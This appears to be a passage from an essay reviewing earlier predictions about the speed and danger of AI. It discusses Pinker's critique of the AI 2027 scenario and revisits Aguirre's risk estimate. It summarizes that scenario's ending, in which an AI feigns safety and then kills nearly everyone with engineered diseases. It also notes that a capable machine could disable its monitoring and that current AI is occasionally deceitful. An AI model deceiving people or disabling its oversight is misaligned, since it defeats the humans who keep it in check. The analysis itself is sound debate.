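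Five days later, Pinker (2026) argued against the doomsayers again in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, criticizing *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander had helped to write. In its darker ending, an AI waits until people believe they have made it safe, gives them cures and prosperity, and then kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. Alexander and his coauthors had thought 2027 the single most likely year for the crucial advances, though their median dates were somewhat later. Pinker pointed out that 2027 was about six weeks away. On 27 November he made his case on the podcast of Michael Shermer, another skeptic of 2015. The summary of *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026) includes the question of whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power, which both men had answered for Brockman almost twelve years before.

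### Speed and danger

Being wrong about the speed of AI progress undermined skeptics' arguments about danger only where those arguments relied on slow progress. Two of Pinker's did. He wrote that there was plenty of time to plan and that progress would be slow enough for people to correct mistakes, and both arguments have lost their main premise. His argument that intelligence doesn't supply its own goals didn't depend on timing. Its weakness, already present in 2015, is that a capable enough machine could disable its monitoring without any wish to dominate.

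People who worried about AI risk also misjudged how soon the danger would come. In 2014, Musk expected something seriously dangerous to happen within five years, or ten at most, but it had not happened by the end of 2024.

Our survival so far, even as AI has become so capable, is only weak evidence that the worriers are wrong about danger too. Suppose one person had put the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2026 at 2%, and another had put it at zero. The first gave a 98% chance to what happened and the second gave it 100%, so our survival favours the second by 1.02 to 1. Most of the worried contributors had also said that the catastrophe would come from machines much more capable than us, which don't yet exist.

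Aguirre's calculation has changed more than anyone's. He multiplied a 10% chance of general AI within thirty years by an illustrative 20% chance that it would kill everyone, which gave a risk of 2%. If general AI by his definition is already here, the first number becomes 100% and the risk becomes 20%. But the second number should also fall below 20%, because he had expected an "insane" assembly of mismatched parts, and the AI that arrived is a single network trained on human writing. It is usually coherent, often helpful and occasionally deceitful. How far the number should fall depends on whether its successors will be as much like us as Clark expected, and on whether that likeness would be reassuring.
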